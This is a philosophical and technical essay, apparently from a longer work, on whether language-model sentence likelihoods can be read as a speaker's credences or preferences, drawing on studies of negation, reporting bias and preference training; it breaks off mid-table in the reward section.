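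Disjunctions also cause a problem, because a disjunction of two incompatible sentences has to rank between its parts. Suppose "It is Monday." has a log-probability of −10, "It is Tuesday." −11, and "It is Monday or it is Tuesday." −20 (again invented). To get a weighted average of −20 from −10 and −11, the interpreter would have to give Monday a weight of −9 and Tuesday a weight of 10. A long disjunction is usually less probable than either part because it takes more words to say.

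Even the order of a disjunction's parts can matter. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports strong ordering effects when language models complete sentences that contain two disjunctions, and points out that "A or B" and "B or A" can be different constructions for people as well. For example, "ends and odds" doesn't convey the same thing as "odds and ends". Davidson's interpreter needs "A or B" and "B or A" to rank equally.

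### Could it be a ranking by credence?

Perhaps the interpreter has mistaken one attitude for another, and the ranking shows what the speaker believes. The ranking would then have to obey the rules for probabilities of sentences. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, require that every logically valid sentence has a probability of 1, and that the probability of "*s* or *t*" is the sum of the probabilities of *s* and *t* when the two are incompatible. So the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, logically equivalent sentences are equally probable, and a disjunction is at least as probable as each of its parts.

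The numbers in the first example are nowhere near this. Converted back from logarithms, the probabilities of "It is raining." and "It is not raining." add up to about 0.00013. The tautology has a probability of about 6 in ten quadrillion, although any coherent believer is certain of it. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove that such a mismatch is unavoidable. If any third string has a nonzero probability, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to less than 1. "Not both *Q* and not-*Q*" is a logical truth for every sentence *Q*, so all these strings should have a probability of 1, but the probabilities of different strings can't add up to more than 1. They also show that some logically equivalent strings must differ in probability.

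Asher and Bhar go on to conclude that language models are bound to make logical errors, and that errors become more certain as their chains of reasoning get longer. That doesn't seem to follow, because it treats the probability of a string as the model's degree of belief. A perfectly logical person would fail the same tests if judged this way. She is certain of every tautology but hardly ever utters one, and each step she adds to a proof makes the exact text less probable, even if every step is correct. Their proof shows that string probabilities aren't degrees of belief for any speaker, rational or not.

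An interpreter who sets aside the numbers as far too small still can't infer from their order which sentence the speaker believes more firmly, partly because the order depends on wording. Suppose a speaker at a window will report the rain with a probability of 0.6 and mention that it is Tuesday with a probability of 0.2. If she has six equally likely ways to report the rain and only one way to say that it is Tuesday, each rain sentence has a probability of 0.1 and ranks below the Tuesday sentence. This effect is called surface-form competition. It has no equivalent in credence, because belief in one rain sentence should carry over to the other five.

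Longer sentences cause a sharper conflict. If we ignore the full stop, every text that begins with "It is raining or it is snowing" also begins with "It is raining", so the longer string can't be the more probable beginning. But the longer sentence must get at least as much credence as the shorter one, because it is true whenever it is raining. Both conditions can hold only if the speaker is certain to continue with "or it is snowing" whenever she has said "It is raining".

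The bound is weaker when the sentences include their full stops. "It is raining." is not the beginning of "It is raining or it is snowing.", so the disjunction can be more probable. For example, the set phrase "It's now or never." is surely more common than "It's now." But the same text can't continue both ways, so the probabilities of the two sentences can't add up to more than the probability of their shared beginning.

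Even with the full stop, however, ranking sentences by log-probability doesn't rank them by credibility. "It is raining.", with a log-probability of −9, has a probability of about 1 in 8,103, so at most 8,103 complete sentences can be as probable. But infinitely many disjunctions must be at least as *credible*, such as "It is raining or it is Monday." and "It is raining or the shop is shut." Nearly all of them are less probable than "It is raining." The same contradiction arises for any sentence with a probability above zero, in any model.

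### Repairing the scores

Rescaling the log-probabilities can't help, because the problem is that the order of the sentences breaks the rules. Taking exponentials, multiplying by a positive constant or choosing a new zero doesn't change that order. A repair has to reorder some of the sentences, and researchers who compare strings of different lengths have two common ways of doing this.

One is length normalisation, which divides a string's log-probability by its number of tokens. This removes the automatic penalty for length, so the counting arguments above no longer apply. If each word and each full stop is one token, "It is raining." scores −9/4 = −2.25 and "It is not raining." scores −12/5 = −2.40. Suppose also, for simplicity, that three wordings of the tautology all have a log-probability of −35.

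| Wording of the tautology | Tokens | Score | Resulting "credence" in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining or it is not the case that it is raining." | 14 | −2.50 | −0.67 |
| "Either it is raining or it is not the case that it is raining." | 15 | −2.33 | 0.44 |
| "Either it is raining or else it is not the case that it is raining." | 16 | −2.19 | 1.42 |

Both weather sentences are above a 14-token tautology and below a 16-token one. Only a tautology of exactly 15 tokens falls between them, and even then the credence of 0.44 comes from a token count and has nothing to do with the weather.

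Real models show the same dependence on tokens. When a word takes two tokens, the second is often easy to predict from the first, which raises the average log-probability per token. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular and plural forms of verbs whose singular has two tokens and whose plural has one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher average. *Under the Influence* (2026) concludes that length normalisation leaves the bias in place but makes it depend on how the tokeniser splits words. A very repetitive sentence should also score well, whether it is a tautology or a contradiction, because each repetition is easier to predict than the last.

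The other repair subtracts a baseline, the log-probability of the same sentence after a neutral opening:

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \log p(s \mid \text{context}) - \log p(s \mid \text{neutral context})$$

If a string is improbable in any context because it is long or has rare words, the subtraction cancels much of this effect. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) uses this score to choose between options such as "moves" (one token) and "stays still" (three tokens). It rejects the average log-probability per token because averaging replaces a bias toward short options with a bias toward predictable ones.

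Baseline subtraction has an interesting property that makes it look better suited to Davidson's purpose than it is. Imagine that the inputs really were credences, and that the context supplied a piece of evidence *E*, say that the street is wet. The score would then rank sentences by the ratio P(*s* | *E*)/P(*s*). For incompatible *s* and *t*, the rules of probability give

$$\frac{P(s \text{ or } t \mid E)}{P(s \text{ or } t)} = \frac{P(s)\,\dfrac{P(s \mid E)}{P(s)} + P(t)\,\dfrac{P(t \mid E)}{P(t)}}{P(s) + P(t)}$$

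This is Jeffrey's desirability axiom, with the ratio in place of desirability. Since the ratio also equals P(*E* | *s*)/P(*E*), the ranking would be that of someone who cared only whether the street was wet. She would rank "It is raining" as good news, "It is not raining" as bad news, and every tautology between them.

The score has the right form, but the derivation assumes that the probability of "*s* or *t*" is the sum of the probabilities of *s* and *t*, and string probabilities don't add up that way. An opening about a wet street makes any talk of rain more probable. It could easily raise the log-probability of "It is raining." by 3 and of "It is not raining." by 2, while lowering that of a tautology about bananas by 3. Both weather sentences would then rank above the tautology again. Even if the inputs were perfect, the "desire" in the ranking would be for whatever context the experimenter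 had typed in.

Experiments give little reason to expect that either repair happens to work. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested both on models that answer questions about pictures. Each raised accuracy when the correct option was the shorter one and lowered it when the correct option was the longer one, so the average gains were small or negative. Hu and colleagues tested how well five scores, including the raw log-probability and the average per token, separate grammatical from ungrammatical English strings in two base models, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. They measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical string outranks a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which would be 0.5 by chance and 1 with perfect separation. No score exceeded 0.75, although the same models picked the grammatical member of a closely matched pair about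 80 per cent of the time. Grammaticality is different from truth or desirability, but an interpreter who can't tell from the scores which strings are sentences can hardly expect to tell from them which sentences are tautologies.

### What measurements there are

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Davidson's rules on recent open models. It measures the probability of a single token in related sentences, using twelve base models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For example, "dog" should be an acceptable completion of either "A Golden Retriever is a …" or its negation, but not both.

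Raw probabilities would be misleading here because a good completion may have a low probability when there are many other good ones. Richardson and colleagues therefore raise each probability by an amount that depends on how many plausible completions the model has at that point. This amount differs between contexts, so the adjustment can change how tokens from different sentences rank against each other, which a simple change of scale could not do.

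Even after this correction, the models met the negation rule better than chance in only 16 to 23 per cent of examples. For pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", of which exactly one should be acceptable, the figure was 9 to 32 per cent. For pairs such as "mammal" and "reptile", it was 49 to 68 per cent.

Richardson and colleagues' results on implication bear directly on credence. Every dog is a mammal, so "a Golden Retriever is a mammal" should be at least as credible as "a Golden Retriever is a dog". The smallest Gemma-3 model gave the broader conclusion the higher corrected probability in about 65 per cent of such cases, but the 12-billion-parameter model did so in only 30 per cent. Richardson and colleagues warn against inferring that larger models reason worse. A natural explanation, which they didn't test, is that people are more likely to call a Golden Retriever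 a dog than a mammal, and larger models are better at predicting what people write.

Post-trained models can have similar trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared eight models' answers to prompts with and without a negation, including those of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models changed their answers in only 29 to 63 per cent of cases, and the open models were more likely to repeat an answer with a high average log-probability.

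All of this concerns single tokens or short answers. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a current open model ranks whole sentences together with their negations, disjunctions and tautologies. For raw log-probabilities, such a test could only show how often the rules fail, since the counting arguments already prove that they do. It would be more useful for the normalised scores, because there is no proof that they follow the rules or that they break them.

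### What the failure leaves open

So the raw likelihood of a sentence doesn't measure how much a speaker wants it to be true or how firmly she believes it. But the arguments for this are about whole strings that compete with every other string, and they don't rule out that a credence or a desirability could be computed from likelihoods.

The simplest candidate compares a sentence only with its own negation. The two weather sentences have log-probabilities of −9 and −12, so the share of "It is raining." in their combined probability is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. The shares of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 by construction, but the shares of two sentences don't constrain the share of their disjunction, and a tautology needn't have a share of 1. Davidson's interpreter would also have to know the word for "not" before she could calculate the shares.

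Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, built a setting in which a similar idea works fairly well. They trained small models on an artificial language in which every sentence says that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. To find a model's credence, they hid the word for "before" or "after" and read off the probability of each. The two words are the only sensible ways to fill the gap, and they make contradictory claims, so the alternatives are a sentence and its negation and not everything a speaker might say. The credences were inconsistent at first, but became more coherent as the models trained on texts they had generated themselves. (The language has no "or" or "not both", so nobody could run Davidson's procedure on it.)

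One can ask a model in ordinary language whether a sentence is true and look at the probability of "yes". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose an account of credence that relies only on next-token probabilities. But Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that such answers can be far from coherent. For the open model they tested, Qwen3.8-27B, the probabilities of a statement and its negation had a sum that differed from one by 0.29 on average. Even coherence wouldn't be enough, because, as they point out, a system that gives each of three exclusive labels a probability of 1/3 for every item would pass all their tests and provide no information about the items.

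Likelihoods can also carry information about truth or meaning without being credences. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that among a model's answers to questions from one dataset, the more probable ones were often more likely to be correct. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) argues that, given certain assumptions about how speakers choose what to say, one can work out which sentences follow from which using a perfect model's string probabilities.

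## When does a sentence's likelihood follow its truth, and when does it not?

People often say things because they are true. If airlines never lost luggage, few travellers would say "My luggage is lost", and a model trained on what people write would give that sentence a lower probability. But facts affect a sentence's likelihood only through writers, who form a belief, decide whether to convey it, and choose their words. Any of these steps can keep a sentence's likelihood from following its truth.

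### From the world to the string

Hu and colleagues begin with the message that a writer means to convey. Call the message $m$, and let $g$ be 1 if the writer words it grammatically and 0 if he makes a mistake. The probability of a string $s$ is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The probability of a string $s$ is a sum over all messages. Each message contributes the probability that someone wants to convey it, $P(m)$, times the probability of wording it with or without a mistake, times the probability that the result is $s$. Hu and colleagues assume that mistakes are rare and that each message has just one correct wording, so a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message.

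Their illustration uses the eight strings formed from "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write much more often about one moon than about several. The same effect appeared in large sets of English and Chinese sentence pairs, where the log-probabilities of a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart rose and fell together, as they should if the two share a message.

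The Earth does have just one moon, so in this case the model's numbers follow a fact. But $P(m)$ is the probability that somebody wants to convey $m$, which is not the probability that $m$ is true. To bring in truth, one has to go back a step, from the message to the writer's beliefs. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, do this with a simple model of a writer who observes the world, forms beliefs, and has some purpose, such as reporting an event or predicting one, that determines what he writes. The assumption of a single wording also has to go. (Hu and colleagues count "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as two messages, though both report the same event.) Combining the two frameworks, and ignoring grammatical mistakes, gives

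$$P(s \mid c) = \sum_b P(b \mid c) \sum_m P(m \mid b, c)\,P(s \mid m, c)$$

where $c$ is the context and $b$ is a set of beliefs that the writer might have. Truth has no term of its own here. It matters only because it influences what people believe.

For a single claim, the formula can be much simpler. Let $q$ be the probability that the claim is true in a situation like the one the context describes. Suppose that a writer conveys the claim with probability $r$ if it is true and with probability $f$ if it is false, and that, either way, he words it as $s$ with probability $w$. Then

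$$P(s \mid c) = \big[\,q\,r + (1 - q)\,f\,\big]\,w$$

If $r$, $f$ and $w$ are the same for every sentence in a ranking, and $r$ is greater than $f$, then ranking the sentences by likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by $q$. If $r$, $f$ or $w$ varies between sentences, the two orders may differ.

At best, the ranking shows how often such a claim is true in such situations. "My luggage is lost" may be probable at a baggage desk because people who go there have often lost something, but the context contains no information about where this traveller's suitcase is.

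### A coin and two writers

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show how much a sentence's likelihood depends on the writer's purpose. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and people can write only "Heads" or "Tails", so wording makes no difference.

Suppose a reporter watches tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. If she always reports what she saw, a perfect language model of her reports gives "Heads" a probability of 0.7, the same as the probability of the event. If she has bet on heads and can bring herself to report only half of the tails, her reports are all still true, but 100 tosses produce, on average, 70 reports of heads and 15 of tails. The probability of "Heads" in her reports is then 70/85, or about 0.82.

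A predictor who knows about the bias but did not see the toss is right 70 per cent of the time if he always writes "Heads". If he writes "Heads" at random in 70 per cent of cases, he is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So if he wants to be right as often as possible, he writes "Heads" every time, and a perfect model of his texts gives "Heads" a probability of 1.

Wagner and Abend give two conditions that together make the word probability equal the event probability for the predictor, with the wording held fixed. The first is correct belief, meaning that his estimate matches the coin's real probability. The second is faithful reporting, meaning that he picks his answer at random in proportion to his estimate. If both conditions fail, the errors might cancel out, but only by luck. Reporting faithfully in this sense makes the predictor less accurate than he could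 be, so there is little reason to expect it from anyone asked for the right answer.

| Writer | What the writer does | Probability of "Heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the toss | Reports every result | 0.70 |
| Saw the toss | Reports every head and half of the tails | 0.82 |
| Did not see it, knows the bias | Guesses at random, in proportion to the estimate | 0.70 |
| Did not see it, knows the bias | Always guesses the likelier side | 1.00 |
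| Did not see it, thinks the coin favours tails | Always guesses the side that seems likelier | 0.00 |

Real models also have their own biases. Wagner and Abend cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which models generally favoured heads over tails, even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

Every row but the last correctly ranks "Heads" as more probable than "Tails". So a likelihood ranking can be right about two rival claims even when the probabilities are far off. It is much less useful for comparing claims about different things. An accurate predictor gives "Heads" a probability of 1 whether the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. This is a serious problem for an interpreter like Davidson's, who wants to know whether the speaker is surer of rain than of finding a quarter. With three or more possible outcomes, the order below the top one needn't mean anything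 either.

Wagner and Abend's own solution is to ask for the probability itself, since "70 per cent" is then the accurate answer. (They also use the difference between reporting and predicting to criticise studies that compare a model's completions with its answers to questions.)

### True things that people don't write

The reporter had a motive for not mentioning tails, but people leave out most true things because everyone knows them. This is called reporting bias. Wagner and Abend mention a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, which found that language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

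The effect can be strong. Suppose that 90 out of 100 bananas are yellow and 10 are green, and that writers mention the colour of one in 50 yellow bananas and one in two green ones. That gives 1.8 mentions of yellow bananas and 5 of green ones, so "green" is nearly three times as probable as "yellow", even though yellow bananas are nine times as common and every writer is honest and correct. In the formula, $q$ is higher for yellow but $r$ is much lower.

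Since $r$ depends on the context, a researcher can sometimes remove the bias by changing the context. After "She asked what colour the banana was, and he told her it was", a writer has to name the colour whether or not it is remarkable. The likelihoods of "yellow" and "green" should be closer to the real proportions of yellow and green bananas, though a writer may still be more inclined to invent such a conversation if the banana has an odd colour.

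Negation makes reporting bias worse. Nearly every bridge is not on fire, but people rarely write this because they mostly deny things that somebody might have supposed. If one bridge in 100,000 is on fire, and writers mention every fire but mention the absence of one only once in a million cases, then "The bridge is on fire" is about ten times as probable as "The bridge is not on fire".

This may be part of the reason why the base models that Richardson and colleagues tested did so badly on negation. People have little reason to write that a Golden Retriever is not a teapot. They are more likely to deny something a reader might believe, such as that it is a guard dog, so the word "dog" can follow "A Golden Retriever is not a …" as well as "A Golden Retriever is a …".

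### False things that they do

A claim can also be likely because people mistakenly believe it. Wagner and Abend consider a model whose answers to "Is Earth flat or round?" match a 2022 survey of American adults, with 80 per cent "round", 10 per cent "flat", and 10 per cent "not sure". The 10 per cent for "flat" is the share of respondents who gave that answer, not the chance that the Earth is flat, and a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't treat it as an estimate of that chance.

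A model trained on ordinary text doesn't even reproduce the survey figures, because some people write about their opinions more than others do. In this example, it still correctly ranks "round" well above "flat". But it would rank a mistake above the truth if most writers shared the mistake, or if its believers repeated it much more often than other people corrected it.

Fiction can make false sentences more likely without anyone believing them. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that the internet has innumerable pages about imaginary worlds, and that it over-represents unlikely events even when it describes the real world. A fantasy novelist and his readers don't believe in dragons, but his writing makes sentences about them more probable.

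Context helps with fiction too. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested three models, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 100 sets of sentences from an experiment on people. One set includes the odd sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." In 92 to 100 per cent of cases, the models gave such sentences a higher probability after a line that made sense of them, such as "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween", than with no context.

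Almost any line about a child might have that effect, so Kauf and colleagues also compared the canary line with "Anna was definitely a very cute child." The word "beak" was more probable after the canary line in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76 to 84 per cent. After the surprising word, the models adjusted quickly and could easily predict the rest of the sentence even without the canary line. Summing over all the tokens can therefore hide a difference that is clear at the key word.

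So the likelihoods roughly followed what was true *according to the context*, as they should in a model that continues stories. We can use them to learn about the world if the context is an encyclopedia entry, but after "Once upon a time" we learn about fairy tales.

### The same claim in other words

Even if every writer believes the same true thing and wants to say it, a sentence that says it can rank low because the probability is split among different wordings of the same claim. This effect, called surface-form competition, is why a sentence about rain with six possible wordings ranked below a sentence about Tuesday with only one. The term comes from a 2021 paper by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, subtitled "Why the Highest Probability Answer Isn't Always Right".

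One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings with the same meaning. Wagner and Abend think this works for simple cases, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but is hard to extend to other cases. For example, it isn't clear which strings "probably heads" should be grouped with, and a longer text may describe many events at once.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a model that assesses a patient. With one prompt, it assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a rewording that adds no information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for urgent phrases is 0.60 both times.

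That total is more stable than its parts, but it is still the probability of using urgent language. To get the probability that the patient's condition is urgent, Dixon adds a calibration step. He uses cases with reference answers to fit a function from grouped phrase probabilities to the probabilities of the conditions, then tests it on new cases. In the example, the function might turn the 0.60 into 0.51.

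Dixon tested the method with two language models, on text compiled from Federal Reserve economic data and on simulated cases whose exact probabilities were known. The method recovered the right probabilities for new cases, and its results were largely stable under paraphrase, though the order of the evidence in the prompt still affected them. Probabilities derived from the models' language also did better than the numbers the models printed when asked for a probability. That counts somewhat against Wagner and Abend's recommendation, although they admit that models' stated probabilities are often poor and expect better training to improve them. But Dixon's method needs a fixed list of conditions, a grouping of phrases by meaning, and reference answers, so an interpreter can't use it to find out what the phrases mean.

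Length and word frequency also affect the wording term, since long strings and rare words are improbable almost anywhere. Hu and colleagues point out that "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", and the rarity of the name is enough to explain this, whether or not Cordelia went. The difference can outweigh a grammatical error. A model may reasonably assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because so few messages are about anyone named Cordelia.

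One of the scores that Hu and colleagues tested is meant to correct for both sentence length and word frequency. It subtracts the logarithm of each token's overall frequency from its log-probability in context, then averages the results over the sentence. This score and the plain average did the least badly in their test of grammar. But correcting for frequency may also remove information that helps in judging truth, since "moon" is a more common word than "moons" partly because Earth has only one.

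### What matched pairs show

It is usually easier to choose sentences for which the unwanted differences are small to begin with. Take two sentences $s$ and $t$, with claims that nobody conveys when they are false, so that $f$ is zero for both. The formula then gives

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid c)}{P(t \mid c)} = \log \frac{q_s}{q_t} + \log \frac{r_s}{r_t} + \log \frac{w_s}{w_t}$$

Only the first term on the right is about truth. If the claims are equally worth mentioning and the wordings are equally common, the other two terms are zero, and the likelihoods are good evidence about the first. Hu and colleagues use a similar argument to defend matched pairs in research on grammar. They keep the message the same and vary the grammar, so that a difference in probability can be attributed to grammar. To study truth, researchers have to keep the wording as similar as possible and vary what the sentence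 describes.

Kauf and colleagues did this with about 2,000 pairs of English sentences. In some pairs, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, so they don't differ in length or word frequency. In others, the sentences differ in the last noun. The models were Mistral, Falcon and MPT, with seven billion parameters each. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the more plausible sentence a higher log-probability, so chance accuracy was 50%. Kauf and colleagues scored people's plausibility ratings the same way.

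| Example pair (more plausible sentence first) | Base models | Post-trained models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher bought the laptop." / "The laptop bought the teacher." | 0.93–0.97 | 0.93–0.94 | 1.00 |
| "The actor won the award." / "The actor won the battle." | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.99 |
| "The nanny tutored the boy." / "The boy tutored the nanny." | 0.71–0.82 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.95 |

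These are good results for such a crude measure, particularly since reporting bias favors unusual events. A boy tutoring his nanny is more worth writing about than a nanny tutoring a boy, but the models usually gave the ordinary event the higher probability.

Post-training mostly made little difference, but it lowered Mistral's score on the nanny pairs from 0.82 to 0.73. The experiment measures plausibility, not truth. People rated how likely or how common such events are, and even an unlikely event, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, has surely happened somewhere. The log-probabilities carry information about what usually happens, which is evidence about a particular case only when nothing more specific is known.

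In most of these pairs, the plausible sentence is also the one whose words most often appear together. Actors and awards often appear in the same texts, so a model might rank the plausible sentence higher without any information about what actors do. Testing this requires pairs in which the words that often appear together form the wrong sentence.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, built such pairs from sentences like "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …". "Doctor" is a typical ending. "Patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible, and only "patient" is closely related to disease. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible because neither can discover anything, but "medication" fits the topic. The researchers tested base models from ten families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, on 154 English pairs for each comparison. The table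 gives the range of scores across models. A score is the share of pairs in which the model gave the possible sentence a higher probability.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.96–1.00 |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 0.86–0.98 |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.87–0.99 |
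| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 0.69–0.79 |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.68–0.85 |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 0.17–0.43 |

In the last row, every model scored below chance. Results for 57 Mandarin pairs were similar, with scores from 0.22 to 0.50. A researcher who saw only the first row might conclude that likelihood separates the possible from the impossible almost perfectly.

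The frequency of the final word also had a large effect. In Michaelov and colleagues' regression, it explained more of the models' successes and failures than either relatedness or typicality did, and they recommend studying it further.

Larger models did no better on the last comparison. Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters scored lowest, at 0.17, while the older Gemma with seven billion scored 0.41. Michaelov and colleagues also followed the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. Scores on the other comparisons generally improved, but scores on this one never rose above chance. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 14 billion parameters, so current models may behave differently, though the trend within the study gives no reason to expect that.

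Michaelov and colleagues put a full stop after the last word, so "discovered by the medication" could not be the start of a longer phrase. People had also rated the impossible English sentences as much less plausible than the possible ones, which suggests that they didn't read them as figures of speech.

This result is also hard to explain by how people write. People who write about a cure mention medication far more often than guests, but they hardly ever write that medication discovered anything. As Michaelov and colleagues suggest, the models probably use a shortcut and give a higher probability to any word that suits the topic. If so, the gap between likelihood and truth has another source, which the formula leaves out because it describes how writers produce sentences, and a model only estimates this.

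The same models may still contain the missing information. Lepori and colleagues used sentences about events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire or with yesterday. They recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its next-token probabilities) at the final full stop. For any two categories, they averaged the difference in activations over many matched pairs of sentences to get a direction in the space of activations. They then classified a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along that direction.

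They tested the method on three other collections, including the one that supplied Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, it did as well as sentence probability or better for every pair of categories, and it kept its advantage when they counted only pairs with misleading words. Results were less clear in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. So a model may have information about what is possible even if its sentence probabilities do poorly on these tests. They may do poorly only because too much else affects the probability of a string. But finding the direction requires sentences that someone has already sorted into possible and impossible.

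### A checklist for comparing likelihoods

The experiments and the formula suggest conditions under which the more likely of two sentences is also more likely to be true. Most of these conditions, listed below, can't be checked without knowing what the sentences mean and who writes such things. A researcher who knows the language can therefore use them as a guide, but Davidson's interpreter would have to do much of her interpreting first.

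- Both sentences are complete statements, and the context settles which person, time and place they are about.
- The context calls for sincere reports about the real world, and not for stories, jokes or guesses that aim only to be right as often as possible.
- People who write in such contexts are usually in a position to know, and no widespread mistake favours either sentence.
- Writers would be about equally ready to mention either claim if it were true. A preceding question about the matter helps. If one claim is too obvious to mention, or much more surprising than the other, the comparison is suspect.
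- The sentences consist of the same words in a different order, or the words that differ are equally common, equally close to the topic and equally long in tokens. If a claim has several common wordings, the researcher adds up their probabilities.
- Neither sentence contains a negation that the other lacks.
- The model does clearly better than chance on similar pairs with known answers, including pairs in which the false sentence has the words that suit the topic better.
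- The conclusion concerns only which of the two claims is more likely to be true. To say how much more likely it is, or to compare it with a claim about something else, one needs a calibration against known cases, like Dixon's.

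## Does training a model on rewards turn likelihood into preference?

A base model's likelihoods depend on what people write. In post-training, developers score the model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more probable. A ranking by likelihood then partly reflects what somebody preferred, which makes it a more promising substitute for Davidson's ranking than a base model's ranking is.

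### Reading the reward back

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train a language model on rewards. Developers first train a base model on examples of good replies. They then have it write pairs of replies to many prompts, ask people which reply in each pair is better, and fit a reward model, a program that scores replies to predict these judgements. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this step (the reference model). According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the penalty is meant to stop the model's language from drifting.

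Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the trained model gives this reply. For each prompt, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The best possible solution is

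$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. Their own contribution was to solve it for the reward and train models on that basis, without a separate reward model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so β times the change in a reply's log-probability equals its reward up to a constant for that prompt.

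Suppose a model reads a boiler's pressure log and writes to the caretaker, and that β is 0.5.

| Reply | Log-probability before | Reward | Reward/β | Unnormalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boiler is leaking." | −4 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| "The pressure has dropped." | −3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −2.6 |

Training reverses the order of the two replies. If every other reply has a reward of 0, log *Z* is about 0.13, and the new log-probabilities are −2.13 and −2.73. Someone who has both models but doesn't know the rewards can subtract the old log-probabilities from the new ones to get 1.87 and 0.27, then multiply by β to get 0.93 and 0.13. Both results are 0.07 lower than the actual rewards, but the difference between them, 0.8, is correct.

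However, the rewards are reflected in how training changes the scores, not in the final ranking. With a β of 1, the scores would be −3 and −2.8, and the reply with the lower reward would still rank first.

In practice, models trained on rewards often still assign the lower likelihood to the reply that raters preferred. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested four open models that developers had trained on comparisons between replies, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma. On one set of comparisons, the models assigned the higher likelihood to the preferred reply in only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs. This is partly because raters tend to prefer longer replies, which usually have a lower total likelihood. Dividing the log-likelihood by length raised the figures to 53 or 54 per cent, but perfect training would typically have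 achieved over 90 per cent. When Chen and colleagues trained a model themselves, training corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the wrongly ordered pairs before the model began to overfit. These models are old, but the formula still applies, so a reward can reverse the order of two replies only if it outweighs the whole gap between their original log-probabilities.

### Saying that there is a leak and wanting one

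Suppose the training works perfectly and an interpreter recovers the rewards. She knows that "The boiler is leaking" received a higher reward than "The pressure has dropped" as a reply to this pressure log. But the boiler is in the same state whichever reply the model gives. A preference about leaks would have to compare a situation where the boiler leaks with one where it doesn't, which the raters never did.

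Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same when the rewards change by any amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, three people might all reward accurate reports about whether a building has a leak. One cares only about accuracy, one owns the building and hates leaks, and one is a plumber who profits from them. In this example, the pressure log settles whether there is a leak.

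| Pressure log shows | Reply | Accuracy only | Owner | Plumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leak | "The boiler is leaking." | 1 | −9 | 6 |
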